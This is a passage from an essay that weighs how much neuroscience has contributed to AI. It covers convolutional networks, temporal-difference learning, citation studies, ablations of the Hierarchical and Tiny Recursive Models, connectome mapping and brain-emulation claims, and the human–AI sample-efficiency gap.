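In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found what they called simple cells, each of which responds to light in one small part of the visual field, its receptive field. Light in one zone of this field excites the cell and light in a neighbouring zone inhibits it, so the cell may respond best to a bar of light in a particular place. Hubel and Wiesel also found complex cells, which respond to such a pattern over a wider area, as if they pooled the signals of several simple cells.

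Kunihiko Fukushima turned this description into a network, the neocognitron, in 1980. Its layers alternate between units that detect a pattern in a small patch of the image and units that pool the results from neighbouring patches. This lets later layers recognise larger shapes even when the shapes move a little. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. As chips became faster and datasets grew, these convolutional networks came to dominate computer vision.

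Hassabis and colleagues consider this a clear case of influence, because the filtering and pooling in these networks came directly from the recordings. Gershman agrees that the recordings inspired the networks, but he found that the 1959 paper contradicts one of the networks' central assumptions.

A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image. In biological terms, this assumes that all cells of one kind have the same receptive field, shifted to different places, which Gershman calls shift invariance. Hubel and Wiesel's cells did not fit this assumption. Their inhibitory zones differed in shape and strength from cell to cell, and their receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, although the area of sharpest vision covers about 1 degree. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye, and nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive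 fields get larger away from the centre of gaze.

The inaccurate assumption is useful because it lets the network use the same weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, at every position in the image. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels fits into 28 × 28 = 784 positions. If each position had its own filter, the layer would have to learn 784 × 25 = 19,600 weights, but with one shared filter it learns only 25.

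The same example gives a rough idea of how much came from the brain. If each of the 784 units were connected to all 1,024 pixels, the layer would have 802,816 weights.

| Design of the layer | Weights to learn | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit connects to every pixel | 802,816 | |
| Every unit connects to its own 5 by 5 patch | 19,600 | about 41-fold |
| All units share one 5 by 5 filter | 25 | 784-fold |

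Small patches match what Hubel and Wiesel found, but identical filters, which save far more in this example, do not. Sharing weights lets the network learn from fewer examples, because once it learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect the same edge everywhere else. Sharing does not reduce the computation needed to run the layer, which still takes 25 multiplications at each of the 784 positions.

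The cortex does have similar detectors all over the visual field, so one could reasonably credit neuroscience with the shared filter and say that the filter only exaggerates this similarity. But the recordings also showed a great deal of variation, and Fukushima could not have learned from them that it was safe to ignore. The reason for ignoring it comes from the task, because a letter is the same wherever it appears on the page.

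Convolutional networks are therefore an example of the third premise, that additions reach the people who build AI. Hubel and Wiesel were studying vision, and part of what they found was later used in an AI system. The example also shows how much work may be left for engineers, since two decades passed between the first recordings and the neocognitron, and another nine years before LeCun's digit reader.

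Neuroscientists later borrowed from AI as well, when they began using convolutional networks as models of the visual system. Gershman notes that even recent models of the early visual areas predict cell activity only slightly better than an untrained network does. He thinks there may still be useful discoveries to make in these areas, but expects AI to supply the ideas needed to make them.

### Temporal-difference learning

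Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of correct answers. Rewards often come late, which makes learning difficult. A backgammon program may make dozens of moves before it wins or loses, and it has to determine which of them helped.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with this by learning from changes in its own predictions. The program keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward it can expect from each situation. One step later it has a better idea of how things are going, and it corrects the earlier estimate:

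new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the program's estimate after the step and its estimate before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones.

Suppose a bell always comes before food, the food is worth 1, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The bell's value starts at 0. After one trial it is 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. After a second it is 0.75, after a third 0.875, and it continues towards 1. Now suppose a light comes before the bell and no food follows. On the first such trial the light's value rises from 0 to about 0.5, because the bell is worth nearly 1 when it sounds. The light gains value although food has never followed it. The bell then loses about half its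 value, because the expected food did not arrive.

Animals behave the same way. Once an animal has learned that a bell predicts food, it begins to respond to a light that predicts the bell. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. A rule that learned only from food could not explain it, because the light's value would stay at 0. Hassabis and colleagues say that research on conditioning was inseparable from the development of TD methods, and that second-order conditioning was especially relevant.

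Gershman compares a 1981 paper and a 1990 book chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory. Both publications set out to explain conditioning and used largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used TD learning, whose theory Sutton had published in 1988. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, one might have expected Sutton and Barto to find the algorithm by 1981. In his account, they spent the years in between working out what problem a reinforcement learner has to solve, and the answer then helped them explain conditioning in animals.

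This shows that the experiments were not enough to produce the algorithm, though they may have been necessary. Research on conditioning gave Sutton and Barto a precise puzzle and a way to check their solutions, and we can't know whether they would have developed the algorithm in the 1980s without it. Gershman says that animal learning inspired TD learning in a weak sense, and that people had used similar algorithms with some success before anyone understood why they worked.

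Part of the disagreement is over what counts as brain science. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience to include psychology, so they credit it with experiments on animal behaviour. Gershman says that biology played very little role, because the important findings about the brain came later. The label makes little difference to the argument about undirected research, because the psychologists who studied conditioning were not trying to build AI either. It does matter to anyone who expects recordings or maps of the brain to have a similar effect, because Sutton and Barto drew mainly on studies of behaviour.

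The evidence from the brain concerns dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to send signals. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys with the TD prediction error. The cells fire when the monkey gets juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a cue predicts the juice, they fire in response to the cue and no longer respond to the juice. If the juice then doesn't come, their firing drops below its usual rate. With the values in the example above, the prediction error is +1 for an unexpected reward, 0 for an expected one, and −1 for an expected reward that doesn't come.

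The dopamine result is a case of convergence, and it came nine years after Sutton's paper. By then engineers had already used TD learning in a backgammon program that played at expert level. The result gave them a reason to think that an intelligent system could rely on the method they already had.

The strength of such a reason depends partly on how neuroscientists found the match. They already knew the algorithm and could look for it in the brain. If they mostly test algorithms that AI researchers have made famous, as Gershman's account of their field suggests, they may overlook a different algorithm that fits equally well. Gershman says that matching the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good. He thinks a match is most useful when ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish between competing algorithms, and he warns against reducing it to a single score for engineers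 to maximise.

He also thinks biology could be a useful guide for particular aims such as saving energy. When Harvard set up an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb, about what a brain uses. The directors did not take up the suggestion.

### Citations between the fields

Citation studies cover far more work than individual histories do, although a citation is only a rough sign of influence. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scientific publications, to trace which fields AI papers had cited since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In a summary of the study, the researchers also report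 that AI has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. Citations of psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and fell steadily until about 1990.

This fits Gershman's view better than Zador's, but citations can miss older influences. An engineer who uses a convolutional network today is likely to cite a recent AI paper rather than Hubel and Wiesel. Hassabis and colleagues also say that AI researchers have often adopted ideas from neuroscience without mentioning it. The fall in citations is therefore stronger evidence that AI is taking few new findings from neuroscience than that the old ones no longer matter.

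Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) examined AI research within neuroscience in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*. They collected papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019, kept those with at least 10 references and 10 citations, and searched titles and abstracts for AI-related terms. Of 855,691 papers, 26,374 (about 3 per cent) contained such a term. The yearly share rose quickly after 2007 but was still only about 10 per cent in 2019.

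These papers came from a fairly separate group of researchers. Some had trained in neuroscience and published little on AI. Others had moved in from mathematics, engineering or similar fields, and they did much more of the AI work. The group as a whole became increasingly isolated in the co-authorship network. Since the 1990s, they have also drawn mainly on technical fields rather than the medical and biological ones that most neuroscientists cite.

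Fontaine and colleagues also counted who cited these papers within a year of publication, and found a shift from medical and biological fields towards technical ones. This could mean that engineers were taking ideas from neuroscience. But the sample includes journals such as *Neurocomputing*, which is classed only as computer science in one of the two databases they used to choose journals, so some of the technical citations may be AI researchers citing other AI researchers.

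A follow-up, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025), used a language model to map the papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, which produced nine clusters. Since the 1990s AI had grown mainly alongside research on neurodegenerative diseases, and citations showed that AI tools developed in one part of neuroscience rarely moved to another.

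Both studies mostly measure the spread of AI into neuroscience, while the argument about AGI depends on ideas moving from neuroscience into AI. They also leave out conference papers, which AI researchers use heavily. They are relevant mainly to the obstacles to spillovers. If it is hard for a method to spread from one part of neuroscience to another, it may be at least as hard for a finding about the brain to reach an AI company.

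### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace a system's brain-inspired part and measure the difference. This can show what would happen to the system without that part, which historical evidence cannot. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) became a good test case in 2025, when several groups ran ablations on it.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and Tsinghua University presented HRM as a design with three features of the brain. Brain areas form a hierarchy, and higher areas handle more abstract information. Higher and lower levels work at different speeds, which the researchers connected with slow brain waves of 4 to 8 cycles per second and fast ones of 30 to 100. Feedback connections let the brain refine its answers repeatedly.

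HRM has two small networks. The fast one updates its state several times while the slow one's state stays fixed. Then the slow network updates once, using the result, and the fast network starts again from the new state. Wang and colleagues describe the slow network as a planner and the fast one as a worker that handles details, but they say the two do not correspond directly to particular brain waves. In their experiments, the slow network updated after every two steps of the fast one, a much smaller difference in speed than between the brain waves they cite.

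An outer loop runs this process up to 16 times, with each pass starting where the last one ended. During training, the program checks the answer after every pass and adjusts the network, a technique called deep supervision.

HRM has only 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned each type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, plus altered copies of them. Its best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 per cent on the public puzzles, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5 per cent. A purpose-built system using the language model Grok-4 reached 79.6 per cent that year, but HRM's score was remarkable for such a small model.

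The foundation that runs the benchmark then tested it. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 per cent on puzzles that were not available online, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation called the first result impressive for such a small model and did not regard the second as meaningful progress. It went on to change one part of the system at a time:

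- When the researchers replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer, the standard network behind language models, of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. They had not tuned the transformer, and HRM used more compute, which may explain some of the gap.
- Going from one pass of the outer loop to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.
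- When they trained the model only on the example pairs of the 400 puzzles it would face, without 560 other puzzles, it still reached 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the full setup.
- Augmentation, which here meant rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle, helped a great deal, but 300 copies did nearly as well as the original 1,000.

The outer loop therefore mattered much more than the separation into planner and worker, and it helped mainly during training. A model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

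The outer loop, which contributed most to HRM's performance, was already known to engineers. ARC Prize points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, had both a refinement loop and a way of deciding when to stop. Wang and colleagues could reply that the outer loop also has a biological motive, since repeated refinement was on their list and they linked deep supervision to brain rhythms that control when learning occurs. But the more specific borrowing from the brain added little to HRM's performance.

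Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies both brains and machines, reached a similar result in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the slow network and doubled the layers in the fast one, which kept the total number of layers the same. The simpler model did about as well or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

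### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological reasoning behind HRM. She proposed the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one two-layer network instead of HRM's two four-layer networks. TRM still keeps two states, but she explains them as the current answer and the working that led to it. The network improves the working several times, then uses it to revise the answer.

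TRM won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. The table gives Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, with scores in per cent. The single-pass network is the same size as HRM but has no recursion.

| Model | Parameters | Difficult Sudokus | Large mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass network | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
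| TRM | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |

Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on Sudoku show that the biologically motivated choices in HRM lowered accuracy. HRM's training method traces each error back through only the last step of each network. Wang and colleagues argued that this saves memory and that the brain is unlikely to store a full history of its own activity. TRM scored 56.5 per cent with this shortcut and 87.4 per cent when errors were traced back through a whole cycle of reasoning. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered the score from 87.4 to 82.4 per cent.

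HRM's use of two states did turn out to help. The score fell to 71.9 per cent when she merged them into one and to 77.6 per cent when she split them into seven. Her explanation of why two worked best does not draw on biology.

Benchmark scores in this area also depend heavily on the test procedure. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a released version of TRM scored about 11 percentage points higher when voting over 1,000 samples than when answering once. Replacing the label that identifies each puzzle with a blank or random one reduced the score to zero. The ARC Prize team had found the same dependence on labels in HRM, which can work only on puzzles whose labels it saw in training. These models have learned to solve particular puzzles from examples, so a high score is weak evidence of general reasoning.

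Later work on HRM casts doubt on the description of the slow network as a planner. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the model's repeated updates can settle into any of several stable states, some of which are wrong answers. HRM usually stays in the first one it reaches, which tends to be the one nearest its starting point. The researchers compare this to guessing.

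### Fast and slow states in 2026

HRM used different networks for its two levels and had states that changed at different speeds. Newer experiments separate these two ideas. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) tested the first in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, comparing shared and separate networks with the same total number of parameters and the same training. Shared networks did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and on a simulation called the Game of Life, and the two were almost equal on arithmetic. Details of training made a larger difference. In one arithmetic test, changing which steps the training method traced errors through raised the score on unfamiliar problems from about 18 to 71 per cent.

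Both versions in that comparison still had a fast state and a slow one, so the result does not show that the difference in speed is useless. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) came closer to testing this in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* by replacing TRM's two states with one. A plain version of this design memorised its training puzzles, with over 99 per cent correct, but solved only 52 to 57 per cent of new Sudokus.

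They then made different parts of the single state change at different rates:

new state = (1 − a) × old state + a × network output

Parts of the state where a is 1 copy the network's latest output, while parts where a is 1/49, the lowest value in the Sudoku experiments, change slowly and average over many steps. The model uses only the slower half to give its answer. With the same number of parameters and the same compute, the new model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 8.4 points on another set of puzzles, and equalled it on mazes. It also scored 5.4 points above TRM's published result on ARC-AGI-1.

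Different speeds were one of the three features that Wang and colleagues took from the brain, and this feature survived in a simpler form. But Glass and colleagues explain its value differently. They think the slow part helps by making memorising harder, since an intermediate result has to persist for many steps before it affects the answer. They also describe networks with several timescales as a classical idea in engineering and cite examples from long before HRM, which someone could have started from without ever reading about brain waves.

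The experiments cover one family of very small models on puzzles, so they cannot show how useful brain-inspired designs are in general. They do show why a model's being inspired by the brain is poor evidence that the brain-inspired parts improve its performance. Readers of the original HRM paper could reasonably have credited its scores to a planner and a worker modelled on the brain. Other groups had to run ablations to find that most of the gain came from the outer loop and the training method.

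## Brain maps, brain simulation and the missing theory

The ideas that AI researchers took from neuroscience came mostly from recordings of single cells and from experiments on behaviour. Neuroscientists can now also map whole nervous systems, at least small ones, producing connectomes that show the neurons and their connections. If people can work out from connectomes how brains learn, mapping projects may supply the ingredient that Venky1024 thought was missing. Otherwise, neuroscientists could keep making maps for decades without bringing AGI any closer.

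### How neuroscientists make a connectome

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each cell from one slice to the next. It sometimes merges two cells or splits one, so people correct its work, a step called proofreading. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Much of the saving came from AI that traces the cells.

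The images show where neurons connect but little of the chemistry. The effect of a synapse depends on the chemical it releases, the receptors on the other side and the electrical properties of the receiving cell. Researchers can count the synapses between two neurons and use the count as a rough measure of how strong the connection is, but the effect may be very different in two pairs with the same count. The images also show little about neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells, often don't show up either.

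A connectome also captures the brain at only one moment. It may contain the results of learning, as extra or larger synapses, but not the rules by which experience produced them. This is the most serious omission for AGI, because those rules are the learning algorithm. An engineer would be in a similar position if they had all the weights of a language model but had never seen the program that trained it.

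Expansion microscopy may supply some of the missing chemical information. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under a light microscope, and they can also label particular proteins. E11 Bio, a research organisation, used combinations of 18 proteins to give neurons distinct signatures in a small piece of mouse brain, which made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The method adds detail but still captures the tissue at only one moment.

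### Worms, flies and mice

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress towards whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The table gives their figures for mapping and recording as of late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | About half |
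| Young zebrafish | 100,000 in the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80 per cent |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million in the brain | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About 1 per cent |
| Human | 86 billion in the brain | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 with one probe |

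John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced cells in coloured pen on printed images. Their map combined parts of five animals. Later maps showed that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so even this tiny nervous system has no single exact diagram.

Simulations of the worm are still partial. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, simulates basic crawling but not learning or navigation by smell. BAAIWorm, from 2024, combines detailed models of 136 neurons with a simulated body, and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards a chemical. The connectome did not give the strengths of the synapses, so BAAIWorm's developers had to adjust them until the network's activity resembled recordings. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons acknowledges sceptics'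 common complaint that forty years after the wiring diagram there is "still no convincing digital worm".

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to missing data on how the neurons behave. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated worm neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the errors kept shrinking at the same rate as data was added, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

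Brain mapping has produced better results in the fly. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron, whereas tracing a single fly neuron in 2018 took more than 11 hours.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a simulation of the whole brain. They set the strength of each connection from its synapse count and used each neuron's predicted chemistry to decide whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. Then they tuned a single number, the effect of one synapse, until sugar-sensing cells made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Without further adjustment, the model's predictions matched experiments in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons, mostly on feeding and on how flies clean their antennae. It correctly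 predicted, for example, that one group of taste neurons discourages feeding. Philip Shiu also co-wrote the review that describes this work, but the comparisons were with measurements from real flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons. They took the wiring from electron microscopy but did not know how strong the connections were or how quickly the cells responded. To estimate these, they assumed that the circuit detects motion and trained the model to detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced properties that earlier experimenters had found in real cells, such as the T4 and T5 cells' preference for movement in one direction. Its performance depended strongly on the right wiring and pattern of excitation and inhibition.

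These two models are good evidence that a connectome contains usable information, but neither provides a learning rule. Shiu's simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and their connections never change. Lappalainen's network did learn, but the researchers chose its task and used a training method from engineering. This fits Gershman's view that neuroscientists need an idea of the computation before they can make sense of the data.

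The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse and then mapped the same cubic millimetre. The results, published in 2025, cover about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Software found the synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

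Mapping the whole mouse brain would be a far larger project. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. That is $100 to $300 of human checking per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software could make proofreading about as cheap as imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. Recording neural activity is harder, because light scatters in tissue and current methods can distinguish single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. For most of a mouse's brain, researchers would have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which they cannot yet do.

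### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly and said it had uploaded a fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses controlled a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The article contrasts this with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

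Independent neuroscientists doubted that the brain data was what made Eon's model walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon had used reinforcement learning to join three published resources: a connectome, a model of part of the visual system and a model of the body. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network connected to the body and trained in the same way might also walk. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

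Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how serious this doubt is in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly. They fed the fly's sensory signals into the worm network and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, said that people building such models should check whether a randomly wired brain does equally well.

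Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, a group that supports emulation research, calls for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. Under one such definition, from Zanichelli and colleagues, a simulation has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes.

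This criticism applies less to Shiu's 2024 model. The researchers adjusted a single number and compared the results with experiments on particular neurons, so a trained add-on could not have produced those results. Walking is a weaker test, for much the same reason that a high puzzle score was weak evidence for HRM's planner and worker.

### The complexity brake

The debate over whether brain data will explain intelligence is older than these maps. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that brain scanning and computing were both improving exponentially. He expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain during the 2020s, and engineers to use the findings to build human-level AI by 2029.

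Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who funded a large brain research institute, answered him in a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that faster computers are not enough, because somebody has to write the software, and that requires a scientific theory of how the mind works. Such theories, they said, don't improve exponentially. The more closely scientists examine a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They thought it was especially strong in brain research, because evolution had refined individual brain structures for particular jobs.

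Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million. Kurzweil assigned roughly half of that, some 25 million bytes, to the brain. That is too little to specify hundreds of trillions of connections one by one, so the genome must describe a limited number of patterns that the growing brain repeats many times and then adjusts through learning.

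This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit needs its own theory. It limits how long the description can be, but the description could still be hard to find. A short program can produce output that nobody can trace back to the program, and the genome works only inside cells, where its interpretation depends heavily on the cell's chemistry.

The record since 2011 partly supports both Kurzweil and Allen. Data collection accelerated as Kurzweil expected, and the cost per neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the first worm map. But understanding of the worm, the animal with the most complete maps, has lagged well behind. Allen would attribute this lag to the complexity brake, while Zanichelli and colleagues would say that researchers are only now getting the recordings they need. Progress on the worm over the next few years should help to decide between these explanations.

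### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. They applied the field's methods to the 6502, a processor used in early Atari game consoles, because engineers fully understand it and they could check the answers. Hobbyists had already photographed the chip and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors, or electronic switches, were connected. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip, record from every transistor and disable any they chose. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

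They began by disabling transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Some losses made no difference, some stopped all three games, and others stopped only one. A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is still not specialised for that game, because each transistor does a small, general job, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to require and the others did not.

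Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the screen's brightness, and used statistics to search for patterns across the whole chip. They found real patterns, including the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's parts. But none of the methods revealed the structure that engineering students learn, in which one part of a processor stores numbers, another does arithmetic and another interprets instructions.

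These methods may work better on a brain than on a processor, because a brain usually copes with the loss of one cell and its regions specialise more clearly than single transistors do. But Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and complete recordings, and could disable any part, which nobody can match for any brain, so more data of the same kind would not have helped them.

Their simulated chip did run the games, however. A programmer who knows the wiring and how a transistor behaves can make a working copy without knowing what the parts are for. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a similar story about a radio. An engineer traces the components and draws the circuit, and can then reproduce the radio, while a biologist takes a hundred radios, removes one part from each and notes the strange noises that result. Supporters of emulation hope to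 copy brains as the engineer copies the radio. But neurons, unlike transistors, are of many kinds, and the connectome does not show how each kind behaves.

### What an AGI builder would have to understand

Byrnes, who expects brain-like algorithms to lead to AGI, thinks Allen's standard is much too high. He distinguishes the brain's learning algorithms, the knowledge and skills they have acquired, and innate drives and reactions, which he places mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus. In his view, developers would need the learning algorithms and some of the innate drives, which tell the learner what counts as good or bad. They could ignore most of the detail in an adult brain, because it reflects what that brain has learned, and the new system would learn for itself.

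*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* argues that researchers who knew what a circuit computes would not have to simulate its cells. Another essay by the same author, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, considers the alternative of measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs, adding the wiring and running the result as a simulation. It argues that working out what a given receptor does for the animal, and how, is easier, even though there may be thousands of such questions.

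Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who has worked on brain mapping, makes a similar case but emphasizes rewards. A system learns by lowering its score on a loss function, which measures error, or raising its score on a reward function. Language models start with a simple loss function based on how well they predict the next word. In 2016 Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain uses many such functions, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. For example, a baby might have one that rewards looking at faces before it has learned what a face is. Marblestone thinks these functions may have been a more important product of evolution than the learning algorithm that uses them.

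If he is right, connectomes could be more useful than the missing learning rules suggest. Genes largely determine the innate circuits, so these should be similar from one animal to the next, and a map could show which signals they send to the parts of the brain that learn. Maps also make other experiments manageable. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that only about 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs of fly neurons are directly connected. An experimenter measuring how neurons affect each other could start with some 2 million pairs instead of 20 billion.

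Both cases depend on the useful part being compact. Byrnes assumes that people can understand the learning algorithm once somebody finds it. If the algorithm consists of hundreds of special-purpose tricks, each adapted to its own brain region, the complexity brake would apply to it too.

### The sample-efficiency gap

One reason to look for such an algorithm is that people are more sample-efficient than AI models, meaning they need far less data to become competent at something. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold. By his figures, it is 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a millionfold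 for one trained on 200 trillion.

He also gives examples from outside language. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count as training, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

One objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies, as Kurzweil did, that the genome is too small to contain the equivalent of a trained model's weights. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. (Kurzweil's figure is smaller because each letter of DNA needs only a quarter of a byte.) Evolution could still have supplied good settings and loss functions, as Marblestone suggests. Patel adds that evolution doesn't explain why models still need huge numbers of examples for each new skill after their basic training.

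A second objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would remove much of the gap. But he doubts that it accounts for the difference, because people born blind or deaf miss much of this information and are just as intelligent.

The third objection is that larger models learn more from each example, and the brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, may simply be larger than any current model. Patel tests this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

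loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If developers split their compute optimally between model size and data, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. Making the model infinitely large removes the parameter term. The data term can then grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss, so the model needs less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, which is far too little to explain the gap.

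The calculation is sound for models that follow this formula, though the formula measures how well a model predicts text, not its competence. The calculation supports Patel's conclusion that people learn in a way that larger versions of the same models would not match.

Other critics question what he is comparing. A commenter in a Hacker News thread, *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), called it "an apples-to-oranges comparison". The commenter likened a person learning something new to a trained model picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which can work even for a new programming language, but admitted that this method is crude and gets worse as the prompt grows. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts the number but argues that it measures "the wrong loop", because the waste occurs in the initial training that produces the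 model. These objections narrow the gap for brief tasks but are weaker for skills that take a person months to learn, since a model loses what it picked up from a prompt unless somebody stores it or retrains the model.

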